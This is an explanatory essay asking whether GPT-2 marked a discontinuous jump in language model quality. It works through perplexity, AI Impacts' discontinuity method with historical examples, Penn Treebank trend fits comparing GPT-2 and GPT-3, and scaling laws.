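# Did language models make a discontinuous jump in text quality around 2019?

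## What changed in language models between 2017 and 2020?

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and can generate text by repeatedly choosing from them. OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, presented it on 14 February 2019, with sample passages that stayed coherent for a page or more. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called the quality of the samples unprecedented, but it also described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of OpenAI's earlier model GPT (now usually called GPT-1), with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the training data. Forecasters have argued ever since over whether this larger version of a known design was in line with earlier progress or well ahead of it.

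### How a language model works

A language model divides text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. Common words get a token of their own and rarer words break into several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, a computer picks one token by some rule (the decoding rule), adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. The same probabilities, multiplied together, give the probability of a whole text, as Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) set out in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-2:

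$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the text and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are its tokens.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm goes through real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Nobody has to label anything because the correct answer is already in the text, so researchers can train on whatever text they can collect.

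Researchers call this first, general stage pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains the same model further on examples of a particular task. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained GPT-1 on books and then fine-tuned it separately for each task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Three passes over the labelled examples were enough for most tasks.

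Zero-shot use skips the second stage and gives the model no worked examples. To summarize a news article with GPT-2, its developers put the article in the prompt (the text the model has to continue), added "TL;DR:" at the end, and took the first three sentences the model generated. Few-shot use also leaves the parameters unchanged, but puts a few worked examples in the prompt. The GPT-2 paper counts its translation and question-answering tests as zero-shot, although their prompts contained example pairs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, calls that usage potentially ambiguous and keeps "zero-shot" for prompts with an instruction and no examples. Under this later, clearer usage, those two GPT-2 tests were few-shot.

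### Perplexity

The standard score for next-word prediction is perplexity. To compute it, researchers take a held-out text, one that the model did not train on, and look up the probability that the model gave to each word that actually occurs. For a text of $N$ words $w_1$ to $w_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the model's average prediction error, which papers also call log loss or cross-entropy loss.

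If a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/40, its error on each word is ln 40, about 3.69, and its perplexity is $e$ raised to that power, which is 40. A model that split its probability evenly among 40 words, one of which was always correct, would get the same score. So would a model that gave half the correct words a probability of 1/10 and the other half 1/160, because the formula takes a geometric mean. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect model would score 1.

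Perplexities from different papers often can't be compared directly, partly because papers calculate them over different units. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) warned that their perplexities per word piece should not be compared with perplexities per word. The difference can be large. GPT-1 had a perplexity of 18.4 per token on its collection of books. If each word took 1.2 tokens on average (an invented figure, for illustration), the same performance would be a perplexity of about 33 per word (18.4 to the power 1.2). For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues made their results comparable by adding up the model's log-probabilities over a whole test set and dividing by the number of words, or whatever other unit earlier papers on that test had used.

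Perplexity scores also depend on the choice of text. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) tested models on news articles from April 2019. Their own models, trained only on news, scored over 5 points better than GPT-2 models, even though the models had the same design and size. They tentatively attributed the gap to the mixture of other material in GPT-2's training text. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a generated page makes sense, because it only tests how well a model predicts the next word of a page that a person wrote.

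### The models before GPT-2

Up to 2017, the leading language models were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary of what came before, called its hidden state. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a computer cannot work on all parts of a passage at once. Information from the start of a long passage must pass through every step to reach the end, which makes long-range connections hard to learn.

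In June 2017, Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the transformer to address both difficulties. Instead of recurrence, it uses self-attention: for each token, the network computes weights over the other tokens and combines information from them according to those weights. Information can therefore pass between any two tokens in one step, however far apart they are in the text, and the computer can process all positions in a training passage at once. In the part of the network that generates text, a mask blocks later tokens, so each prediction uses only the tokens before it.

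"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017 as a design for translation that took considerably less computation to train than earlier systems. The smaller of its two main versions, with 65 million parameters, trained for twelve hours on eight graphics processors and beat every previously published system on a standard English-to-German test. Because the design made such good use of parallel hardware, it was an obvious candidate for larger models.

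GPT-1 followed in June 2018. It kept only the half of the transformer that generates text, and it was trained on BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. Radford and colleagues chose books because they contain long unbroken passages, from which a model can learn how distant parts of a text are connected. But they judged GPT-1 by its scores after fine-tuning, which were the best so far on 9 of 12 datasets, and none of the 12 required writing a passage of text. Probably few people outside OpenAI knew in 2018 how well GPT-1 could write, which makes it harder now to say how much GPT-2 improved on it.

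Google's BERT, which came out in October 2018 and drew the most attention of any model that autumn, also gave little evidence about the quality of generated text, because it was trained on a different task. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in each passage, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Context on both sides helps a model interpret a finished sentence. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the larger BERT scored 80.5 against GPT-1's 72.8. The smaller BERT, which Google had deliberately made the same size as GPT-1, also beat it on every task.

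When a program writes a new sentence, however, there are no words to the right of the next one. Devlin and colleagues noted that the left-context-only form of the transformer is suited to text generation. BERT's training also doesn't produce a chain of next-word probabilities, so BERT has no ordinary perplexity to compare with GPT-2's. BERT was influential, but it belongs to a related line of work, and its test scores are weak evidence of the trend in generated text.

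| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks | up to 2017 | varied | mostly one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction | language modelling, translation |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 65 million and 213 million | 4.5 million English–German and 36 million English–French sentence pairs | translation |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | over 7,000 books, about 800 million words | fine-tuning for language-understanding tasks |
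| BERT | October 2018 | 110 million and 340 million | the same books plus English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | fine-tuning for language-understanding tasks |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion (largest of four) | 8 million web pages, 40 GB | next-word prediction, tasks without fine-tuning |
| Grover | May 2019 | 1.5 billion (largest of three) | news articles, 120 GB | generating and detecting fake news |
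| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | 17 billion | – | text generation, question answering, summaries |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly web pages, with books and Wikipedia | tasks from a prompt, with few or no examples |

### What GPT-2 changed

Radford and colleagues list the design differences between GPT-2 and GPT-1 in a single paragraph. They moved layer normalization, a step that keeps the values inside the network within a steady range, to the start of each block and added another at the end of the network. They scaled down some of the parameters' starting values to account for the greater number of layers. They also enlarged the vocabulary and doubled the context, the preceding text that the model can use, from 512 to 1,024 tokens. Of these changes, the longer context seems the most likely to have improved coherence over a full page, though the paper has no experiment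 that isolates its effect.

GPT-2 was much larger than GPT-1, with 48 layers instead of 12 and about 13 times as many parameters. It had only four to five times as many parameters as the larger version of BERT.

The training text became more varied as well as larger. GPT-1 had trained only on fiction. For GPT-2, OpenAI wanted a wider range of text and first considered Common Crawl, a huge public scrape of the web, but found too much of it unintelligible. It instead built WebText from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links that had earned at least 3 "karma", the site's measure of approval. WebText held about 8 million documents, including news reports, reviews and forum posts. OpenAI left out Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it. Some of the difference a reader notices between the two models may therefore come from the subject matter rather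 than greater skill.

These causes can be partly separated. OpenAI trained four models on WebText, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters. It called only the largest GPT-2, though most people now use the name for all four. Comparing the four shows the effect of size when the training text stays the same. The smallest is the same size as GPT-1, so it gives some idea of what GPT-1 might have been with better data. When the paper appeared, all four models' fit to WebText was still improving with more training.

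Between GPT-1 and GPT-2, OpenAI changed how it tested the model perhaps as much as it changed the model itself. GPT-1's paper is mostly about fine-tuning, with a short section on zero-shot behaviour. For GPT-2, OpenAI dropped fine-tuning and reported how the pretrained model responded to a prompt. The model achieved record scores on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, but its results on tasks such as translation were much more uneven.

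Other groups reached GPT-2's scale within months. Grover, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, uses GPT-2's architecture at up to the same size, and its largest version took two weeks to train. Zellers and colleagues designed it to write news articles from a headline, date, author and website, and to detect such articles. Microsoft announced *Turing-NLG*, with 17 billion parameters, in February 2020. Microsoft opened its post with a summary that the model had generated, and offered academics a demonstration. According to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020), Microsoft described it as the largest language model published to date.

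GPT-3 followed about four months later and was ten times larger. Brown and colleagues described their method as close to GPT-2's, with a fairly straightforward increase in model size, data and length of training. They also listed the sizes of transformer language models since 2018: 100 million parameters, then 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, is one of several large increases on that list. The list does not show whether text quality rose as steadily as the number of parameters.

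### A release in stages

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 it did not publish the full model. It gave its fear of misuse as the reason, with fake news, impersonation and automated abuse or spam among its examples. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, record what came out when:

- **February 2019:** the smallest model.
- **May 2019:** the second model, together with a large set of outputs from all four.
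- **August 2019:** the third model.
- **November 2019:** the full model of 1.5 billion parameters.

Some sources list the three smaller GPT-2 models as having 124, 355 and 774 million parameters, while the original paper lists the same models as having 117, 345 and 762 million.

The delay makes the first reactions weaker evidence of the full model's quality. For the first three months, nearly everyone outside OpenAI had only a version about the size of GPT-1 to experiment with, and had to judge the full model from samples OpenAI had published. OpenAI said it had chosen the samples in its announcement by hand. It thought them "not too unrepresentative", and added that a good sample usually took a few tries and that about half the attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable. A few press outlets had access to the full model from the start, and some research partners got it later.

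In May, OpenAI released roughly 250,000 samples for each model and setting, far more than anyone could have picked by hand. Researchers could now compare the four model sizes on text that nobody had selected for quality, but they still could not give the largest model their own prompts. Students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2 in August, and OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model in November.

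## What counts as a discontinuity, and how is its size measured?

Most people who read GPT-2's samples in February 2019 had not been following the trend in text quality, so they could have been astonished even if the trend had not broken. Checking for a break requires a measure of text quality, a record of earlier results on that measure, and a rule for predicting later results from that record. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, has worked out such a rule in detail. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would suggest, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came.

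### AI Impacts' method

The group wanted to know how often technologies jump, as a starting point for judging whether AI would. For each case, its researchers worked through these steps:

1. They looked for a technology that might have jumped, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from outsiders.
2. They chose a measure, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day, and collected past figures for it. They strongly preferred measures for which they could find data.
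3. They settled on a past rate of progress, usually linear or exponential. If growth had sped up, they had to decide whether to call it one exponential trend or two linear ones.
4. For each new result, they worked out how many years of progress it represented at the past rate, and subtracted the years that had actually gone by.

For a linear trend, the last step is

$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

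where $y_0$ is the last result before the new one, $y_1$ is the new result, $t_0$ and $t_1$ are their dates, and $r$ is the past rate of progress per year. In AI Impacts' own example, the last result was 600 units, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and five years later a new development reached 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

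For an exponential trend, the calculation uses ratios instead of differences. At 600 units, growth of 2 units a year is a third of a percent. If the trend had been exponential at that rate, getting from 600 to 800 would have taken about 86 years, and the discontinuity would be 81 years.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It also makes a subjective judgment about whether each one is robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives an example from the Egyptian pyramids. The record height for structures had risen from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years before the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. Grace, one of the investigation's main researchers, counts that jump as robust. The next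 pyramid, at Meidum, was also a large discontinuity by the formula, but she does not count it as robust because it was unclear what trend to expect after Djoser.

The investigation covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology:

| | All of 10 years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

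The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can break several trends. Ten events produced all of the large, robust ones. The robustness test removes more than three-quarters of the 88 discontinuities.

AI Impacts warns that these figures do not show how common discontinuities are. It picked cases that looked likely to contain one, so the share of trends with a large, robust discontinuity (32%) is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

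In *All of NunoSempere's Comments + Replies*, Nuño Sempere describes trying to get a fairer estimate of how often technologies see big discontinuities. He took 50 technologies, which he considered a random enough sample, from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged that 12 (24%) had seen one. He guessed that about a third of those, or 4 in 50, would pass as large and robust under AI Impacts' stricter method. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found discontinuities in only three, which gives his discount some support. Sempere also suspected that his interest in the subject might lead him to see too many discontinuities.

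A reply to Sempere accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history, but put the chance much lower for one at a particular moment chosen in advance. A base rate for a technology's whole history is therefore only weak evidence for or against a jump in 2019, and evidence about the models themselves should easily outweigh it.

### AlexNet and the trouble with counting in years

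AI Impacts completed two case studies of AI, on chess and image recognition, and none on text. In chess, it found no discontinuity of more than ten years in the rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018. In image recognition, it studied AlexNet, the neural network whose result in the 2012 ImageNet competition did much to start the boom in deep learning. It found that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years either, whether it measured progress by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse.

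This finding is weaker than it sounds. AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare AlexNet with, 2010 and 2011, so a single year's change set the expected rate. A ten-year threshold is also very hard to reach in a field that is improving quickly. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the best error rate fell from 33% one year to 30% the next, a 3-point improvement. To be ten years early, a program entered the following year would need eleven years of progress, or 33 points. Only 30 points are left, so even a program that made no mistakes would miss the threshold.

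A logarithmic scale removes that ceiling, but the program would still have to cut its error rate by nearly two-thirds in a year, to about 10.5%. If the first year's figure had been 31.5% instead of 33%, the old rate of progress would have been half as high, and the same new result would have counted as twice as many years of progress on the linear scale.

The threshold is much easier to pass in slow fields. Grace reports that the SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts put the discontinuity at around 400 years of progress, using Royal Navy warships as the comparison. If a quantity had been doubling every year, the same fivefold increase would be worth only 2.3 years. The computing power used to train the largest AI models was doubling every few months in the years before GPT-2. At that pace, a sudden ten-thousandfold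 increase would be worth less than four years of progress, too little to qualify as a moderate discontinuity.

The transformer was 20 months old when OpenAI announced GPT-2, so a ten-year discontinuity would have been six times as long as the history of transformer language models. For a field this young, it makes more sense to report the estimated jump in years and the length of the record it is based on than to ask whether the jump passes ten years. A jump of one or two years could be important even though AI Impacts would not have listed it.

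### Choosing a measure

Anyone who looks hard enough after the event can probably find some measure on which almost any advance was a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was a discontinuity of 2,085 years in the time needed to send a message of 140 characters. But the telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would, according to Grace, have arrived sooner by ship.

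Aircraft are another example. Flight speed records between 1903 and 1976 contain only one discontinuity of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956. Yet the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a 351-year discontinuity in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. According to Grace, planes had been getting faster before then, but that progress didn't count on the Atlantic measure until they could fly far enough to cross. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was already about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909. With enough range, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, and AI Impacts would not have recorded a discontinuity.

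A jump can also appear on a measure that nobody was trying to improve. Rohin, a commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, uses his own education as an example. Practice in physics lets him learn abstract algebra much faster than most beginners. His ability therefore seems to jump in algebra but not in physics, because physics was what he had been trying to learn. Similarly, GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next token, so a sudden gain in translation, for example, would be compatible with steady progress at next-token prediction.

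Finding a smooth measure after the event is just as easy. Coronavirus infections followed a smooth curve in early 2020, yet the pandemic still surprised most governments. Some critics therefore think it is nearly useless to ask whether progress was "continuous", and would rather ask whether it came too fast for the people affected to respond. European shipbuilding may have improved gradually, but the Aztecs experienced the result as a sudden change. This criticism is fair when someone searches through measures until one gives the desired answer. It is weaker when researchers were already tracking the measure before the supposed jump, as they were with perplexity.

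It also matters how close a measure is to what people want. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* limits its general claim to natural and desirable measures, on which discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare. The group's historical data fit that view. Sixteen of its trends tracked features that are good to have but are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and 11 of those had a large discontinuity. None of the six trends that tracked something closer to how well the product did its job had one. Six is a small number, and AI Impacts did not choose its cases at random. Still, a jump in how convincing readers find a page of text would probably mean more than a jump in the number of parameters.

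### The choice of scale and trend

Even with the measure fixed, the result depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. For the tonnage of Royal Navy warships from 1637 to 1876, AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities when it assumed linear or exponential growth. It found none when it used a hyperbolic curve, which rises faster and faster until it becomes infinite at a particular date. With a hyperbolic curve, the Great Eastern's 400-year discontinuity falls to 11 or 13 years. The hyperbola did fit the warship data better, but nobody could have expected tonnage to follow it much longer.

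Dividing a record into several trend lines can increase the number of discontinuities found. Land speed records contain no discontinuity of more than ten years if one straight line is fitted to the whole period, but AI Impacts found four, of between 12 and 25 years, using several shorter lines.

For language models, the scale matters at least as much. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the best perplexity on some test fell from 40 to 32 in one year and from 32 to 20 in the next. The second year's improvement has three reasonable sizes:

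- **Perplexity itself:** a fall of 12 points against 8 the year before, or 1.5 years of progress in one. The discontinuity is half a year.
- **The logarithm of perplexity**, which is the model's average prediction error: 2.1 years of progress, for a discontinuity of 1.1 years.
- **The inverse of perplexity**, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct words: 3 years of progress, for a discontinuity of 2 years.

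All three answers are for the same models on the same test, but the largest is four times the smallest. Any estimate for real models should therefore be reported with its scale, and preferably on more than one scale.

A sudden improvement can be a single step or the start of a faster trend. The maximum temperature at which materials superconduct rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until a discovery in 1987 produced a discontinuity of 140 years. Afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Telling a step from a faster trend requires results from before and after the jump, and in early 2019 nobody had results from after GPT-2.

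### Spending or technique

AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity whatever caused it, and several of its cases involved unusual amounts of money. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a discontinuity of around seven thousand years. Grace notes that these weapons used newly discovered physics and that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, could fire a projectile 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building.

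Forecasters discussing Sempere's estimate argued over how to treat such cases after he suggested that GPT-3 was perhaps a discontinuity for language models. An objector answered that OpenAI had found a regular relation between a model's size and its prediction error, built a larger model, and got roughly the predicted error. In the objector's view, any jump was in spending, which has limits and can be tracked by outsiders. The objector allowed that spending on language models might have jumped earlier, in 2018 or 2019, but doubted it.

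Others replied that the test should be how far and how soon GPT-3 lowered the perplexity record, regardless of whether OpenAI had expected the result. They also pointed out that GPT-3 might be a discontinuity in reasoning or writing even if it wasn't one in perplexity.

Under AI Impacts' definition the second group is right, because the definition compares dates and results, not causes. But the cause matters a lot for forecasting. If a new technique caused the jump, another could follow without warning, whereas if a larger budget caused it, spending should rise before the next one, and no laboratory can keep multiplying its budget by ten. Whatever jump GPT-2 made over GPT-1 probably came mostly from scale and partly from more varied training text.

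### Three kinds of jump

People who argue about whether language models jumped often mean different things by the word.

AI Impacts measures **jumps over time**, in which the best system available on some date is well ahead of what earlier systems led people to expect by then.

A **jump with model size** is a sharp rise in a score as models get larger, regardless of when they were released. Researchers can test for one using OpenAI's four sizes of GPT-2. A jump with model size can happen without a jump over time, and vice versa. Even if quality rises smoothly with size, the public sees a jump over time when a laboratory goes straight from a small model to one a hundred times larger. Conversely, an ability might appear abruptly somewhere between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, but progress over time may look gradual if laboratories take several years to cross that range in small steps.

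A **jump in usefulness** happens when steady improvement takes a system past the point at which people can do something new with it, as when planes gained the range to cross an ocean. Long texts are likely to have such a point because mistakes add up. Suppose that a reader gives up on a page at the first sentence that makes no sense. If 90% of a model's sentences make sense, and mistakes fall at random, the reader will finish about 12% of its twenty-sentence pages. If the share of sentences that make sense rises by 7 percentage points, to 97%, the reader will finish about 54%.

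When a model becomes useful depends on who is using it, since a spammer may accept pages that an editor would reject. It also depends on access. Most people could not use the full GPT-2 until the last stage of its release, however good its text was.

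## Did language-modelling scores break their trend?

Perplexity is a good measure to check for a break, because researchers had been competing to lower it on the same few texts for years before GPT-2. On Penn Treebank, a standard test text, GPT-2 was a little over a year ahead of a simple trend line and GPT-3 was about four years ahead. Both figures change a lot depending on which earlier scores are used to fit the line. GPT-2 also had far more training text than the models it beat, which makes the comparison less fair.

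### GPT-2's scores

Radford and colleagues tested all four sizes of GPT-2 on texts that other researchers had used for years, without training the models on any of them. Enwik8 is scored in bits per byte and text8 in bits per character, which are both versions of the average prediction error. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Test text | Earlier record | 117 million parameters | 345 million | 762 million | 1,542 million |
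|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-2 (perplexity) | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word (perplexity) | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |
| enwik8 (bits per byte) | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| text8 (bits per character) | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

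GPT-2's lead over earlier models depended heavily on how much training text came with the test, and it mostly disappeared where those models had plenty to learn from. Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 supply only 1 to 2 million tokens of training text, and GPT-2 lowered the record by 23% on the first and by more than half on the second. WikiText-103 also consists of Wikipedia articles but has about 50 times as much training text as WikiText-2, and GPT-2 lowered the record there by less than 5%.

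On One Billion Word, the largest of these datasets, GPT-2's perplexity was nearly twice the record. Radford and colleagues thought this was probably due to a combination of the dataset's size and preparation. The dataset's makers had shuffled its sentences, so GPT-2 couldn't use the preceding paragraph to predict the next word, and its long context was of almost no use. The specialist models, unlike GPT-2, had trained on sentences prepared in the same way.

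Larger models scored better on every text. The smallest model, which is the same size as GPT-1, fell well short of the Penn Treebank record, and the next largest fell slightly short. Better training text alone would therefore not have broken that record at GPT-1's size. It would have been enough on WikiText-2, where even the smallest model comfortably beat the previous best score.

### The Penn Treebank calculation

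Penn Treebank has 929,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing. A convenient starting point is the perplexity of 78.4 that *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014) reports for a large LSTM. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network that controls what it carries forward from earlier text. Merity, Keskar and Socher reached 52.8 in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017). Three months later, *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) lowered the record to 47.69 by changing how the network computes its probabilities. The last record before GPT-2 was 46.54, from *FRAGE* (2018), a method for representing rare words better.

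| Date | Model | Best perplexity | Natural logarithm | Perplexity without adapting to the test text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Large LSTM | 78.4 | 4.362 | 78.4 |
| August 2017 | LSTM of Merity and colleagues | 52.8 | 3.967 | 57.3 |
| November 2017 | *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* | 47.69 | 3.865 | 54.44 |
| September 2018 | *FRAGE* | 46.54 | 3.840 | 53.31 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 35.76 | 3.577 | 35.76 |
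| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.50 | 3.020 | 20.50 |

Other models set records between 2014 and 2017, so four earlier points give only a rough line. A least-squares fit to their logarithms, with $t$ in years since September 2014, is

$$\ln P = 4.354 - 0.137\,t$$

where $P$ is the perplexity. On this line, perplexity falls by about 13% a year.

GPT-2 appeared at $t = 4.42$, when the line gives a perplexity of 42.5. To find when the line reaches GPT-2's actual score, solve for $t$:

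$$t = \frac{4.354 - 3.577}{0.137} \approx 5.67$$

That is May 2020, so GPT-2 was about 1.3 years early. The same calculation for GPT-3 gives $t \approx 9.73$, or the middle of 2024. Brown and colleagues published its score at $t = 5.67$, about 4.1 years early.

Other reasonable choices give quite different answers:

| Earlier scores and scale | Expected perplexity in February 2019 | GPT-2 ahead by | GPT-3 ahead by |
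|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores from September 2014, logarithm | 42.5 | 1.3 years | 4.1 years |
| Best scores from August 2017, logarithm | 44.3 | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Best scores from November 2017, logarithm | 46.0 | 8.6 years | 26 years |
| Scores without adapting, from September 2014, logarithm | 49.5 | 3.2 years | 7.4 years |
| Best scores from September 2014, perplexity itself | 40.3 | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |

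A trend that starts in November 2017 rests on only two points, ten months apart, in a slow period. It puts GPT-3 26 years ahead, which would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold but is weak evidence. A straight line through perplexity itself puts GPT-2 only half a year ahead. That estimate is probably too low, because the line would reach a perfect score of 1 in late 2023, and progress had to slow down before then.

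The row for scores "without adapting" excludes methods that adjust to the test text during the test, which three of the four earlier records relied on. One, called dynamic evaluation, keeps training the model on words it has already had to predict. Another, the neural cache, raises the probability of words that have appeared recently. OpenAI used neither for GPT-2 or GPT-3. Without these methods, the earlier scores are worse and GPT-2's lead grows to 3.2 years. This is a fairer comparison of the models themselves, but AI Impacts' definition uses the best score by any method. A lead of one to three years seems a reasonable summary for GPT-2.

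Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, plotted Penn Treebank scores in the same way and judged that GPT-3 had arrived one or two years early, which he considered an unremarkable discontinuity. The 4.1-year figure combines the leads of GPT-2 and GPT-3 over the trend before 2019. Barnett's estimate is lower, probably because his trend already included GPT-2. From September 2014 to GPT-2, the logarithm fell by 0.178 a year. GPT-3 lowered it by another 0.556 in 1.25 years, a drop that would have taken 3.1 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' formula therefore gives a discontinuity of 1.9 years, within Barnett's range.

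### How comparable are the scores?

The earlier models in the table learned from Penn Treebank's training text, so their designers competed to get as much as possible out of very few words. GPT-2 learned from WebText. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues counted 16.2 billion words in an extended, 96-gigabyte version of WebText. At the same ratio, the original 40 gigabytes would contain about 6.8 billion words, more than 7,000 times as many as Penn Treebank's training text.

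A large recurrent network trained on web text in 2017 might have lowered the Penn Treebank record well before GPT-2 did. If so, some of GPT-2's lead came from breaking the convention of training only on the benchmark's own data, rather than from a new ability to model text. GPT-2's tiny gain on WikiText-103 makes this more plausible.

The format of Penn Treebank, by contrast, put GPT-2 at a disadvantage. *Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling* (2024) describes the standard version as all lower case, with every number replaced by the letter N and every word outside the 10,000 most frequent replaced by an unknown-word marker. A model trained on Penn Treebank soon learns these conventions. GPT-2 had hardly seen them, because the marker occurs only 26 times in its training data, WebText.

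To reduce this handicap, Radford and colleagues wrote reversible rules that restored the test texts to something closer to ordinary writing. The rules lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. If the gain on Penn Treebank was in that range, GPT-2 would have scored between 38 and 41 without the rules, and its lead over the first trend line would have been 0.3 to 0.8 years. Later researchers have had to make similar choices. *Any-Precision LLM* (2024) splits the unknown-word marker into five ordinary characters, because treating it as a special token would significantly raise a model's perplexity.

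Overlap between training and test text is a smaller concern. Of the eight-word sequences in Penn Treebank's test text, 0.88% also occur in WebText and 2.67% occur in Penn Treebank's own training text, so the earlier models had more exact repetition to benefit from than GPT-2 did. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues dropped the Wikipedia-based tests, which were entirely in the training data, and One Billion Word, much of which was. They kept Penn Treebank because it predates the modern internet. The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 on traditional perplexity tests therefore depends on this one small, oddly formatted text.

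The amount of training text is probably the most important of these differences. It means that the Penn Treebank line measured a narrower skill before 2019 than after, though GPT-2's score is no less of an advance in predicting text.

### Scaling laws

A trend over time treats progress as if the calendar caused it. Scaling laws instead relate a model's prediction error to the resources that went into it. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, published one for word-level language models 14 months before GPT-2. The team, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, trained recurrent networks on between 0.1% and 40% of One Billion Word and looked for the best model size at each step. The error followed a power law,

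$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{-0.0656}$$

where $m$ is the amount of training text and $\alpha$ is a constant. Doubling the text lowers the error by about 4.4%. Halving the error would take some 39,000 times as much text. When the researchers tried networks with different internal structures, the curve moved up or down but kept almost exactly the same slope.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended this work to transformers in January 2020. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found separate power laws for model size, data and training compute. When compute is the limit, and is divided sensibly between a larger model and longer training, the law is

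$$L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^8}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $L$ is the average prediction error per token and $C$ is the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. Ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%.

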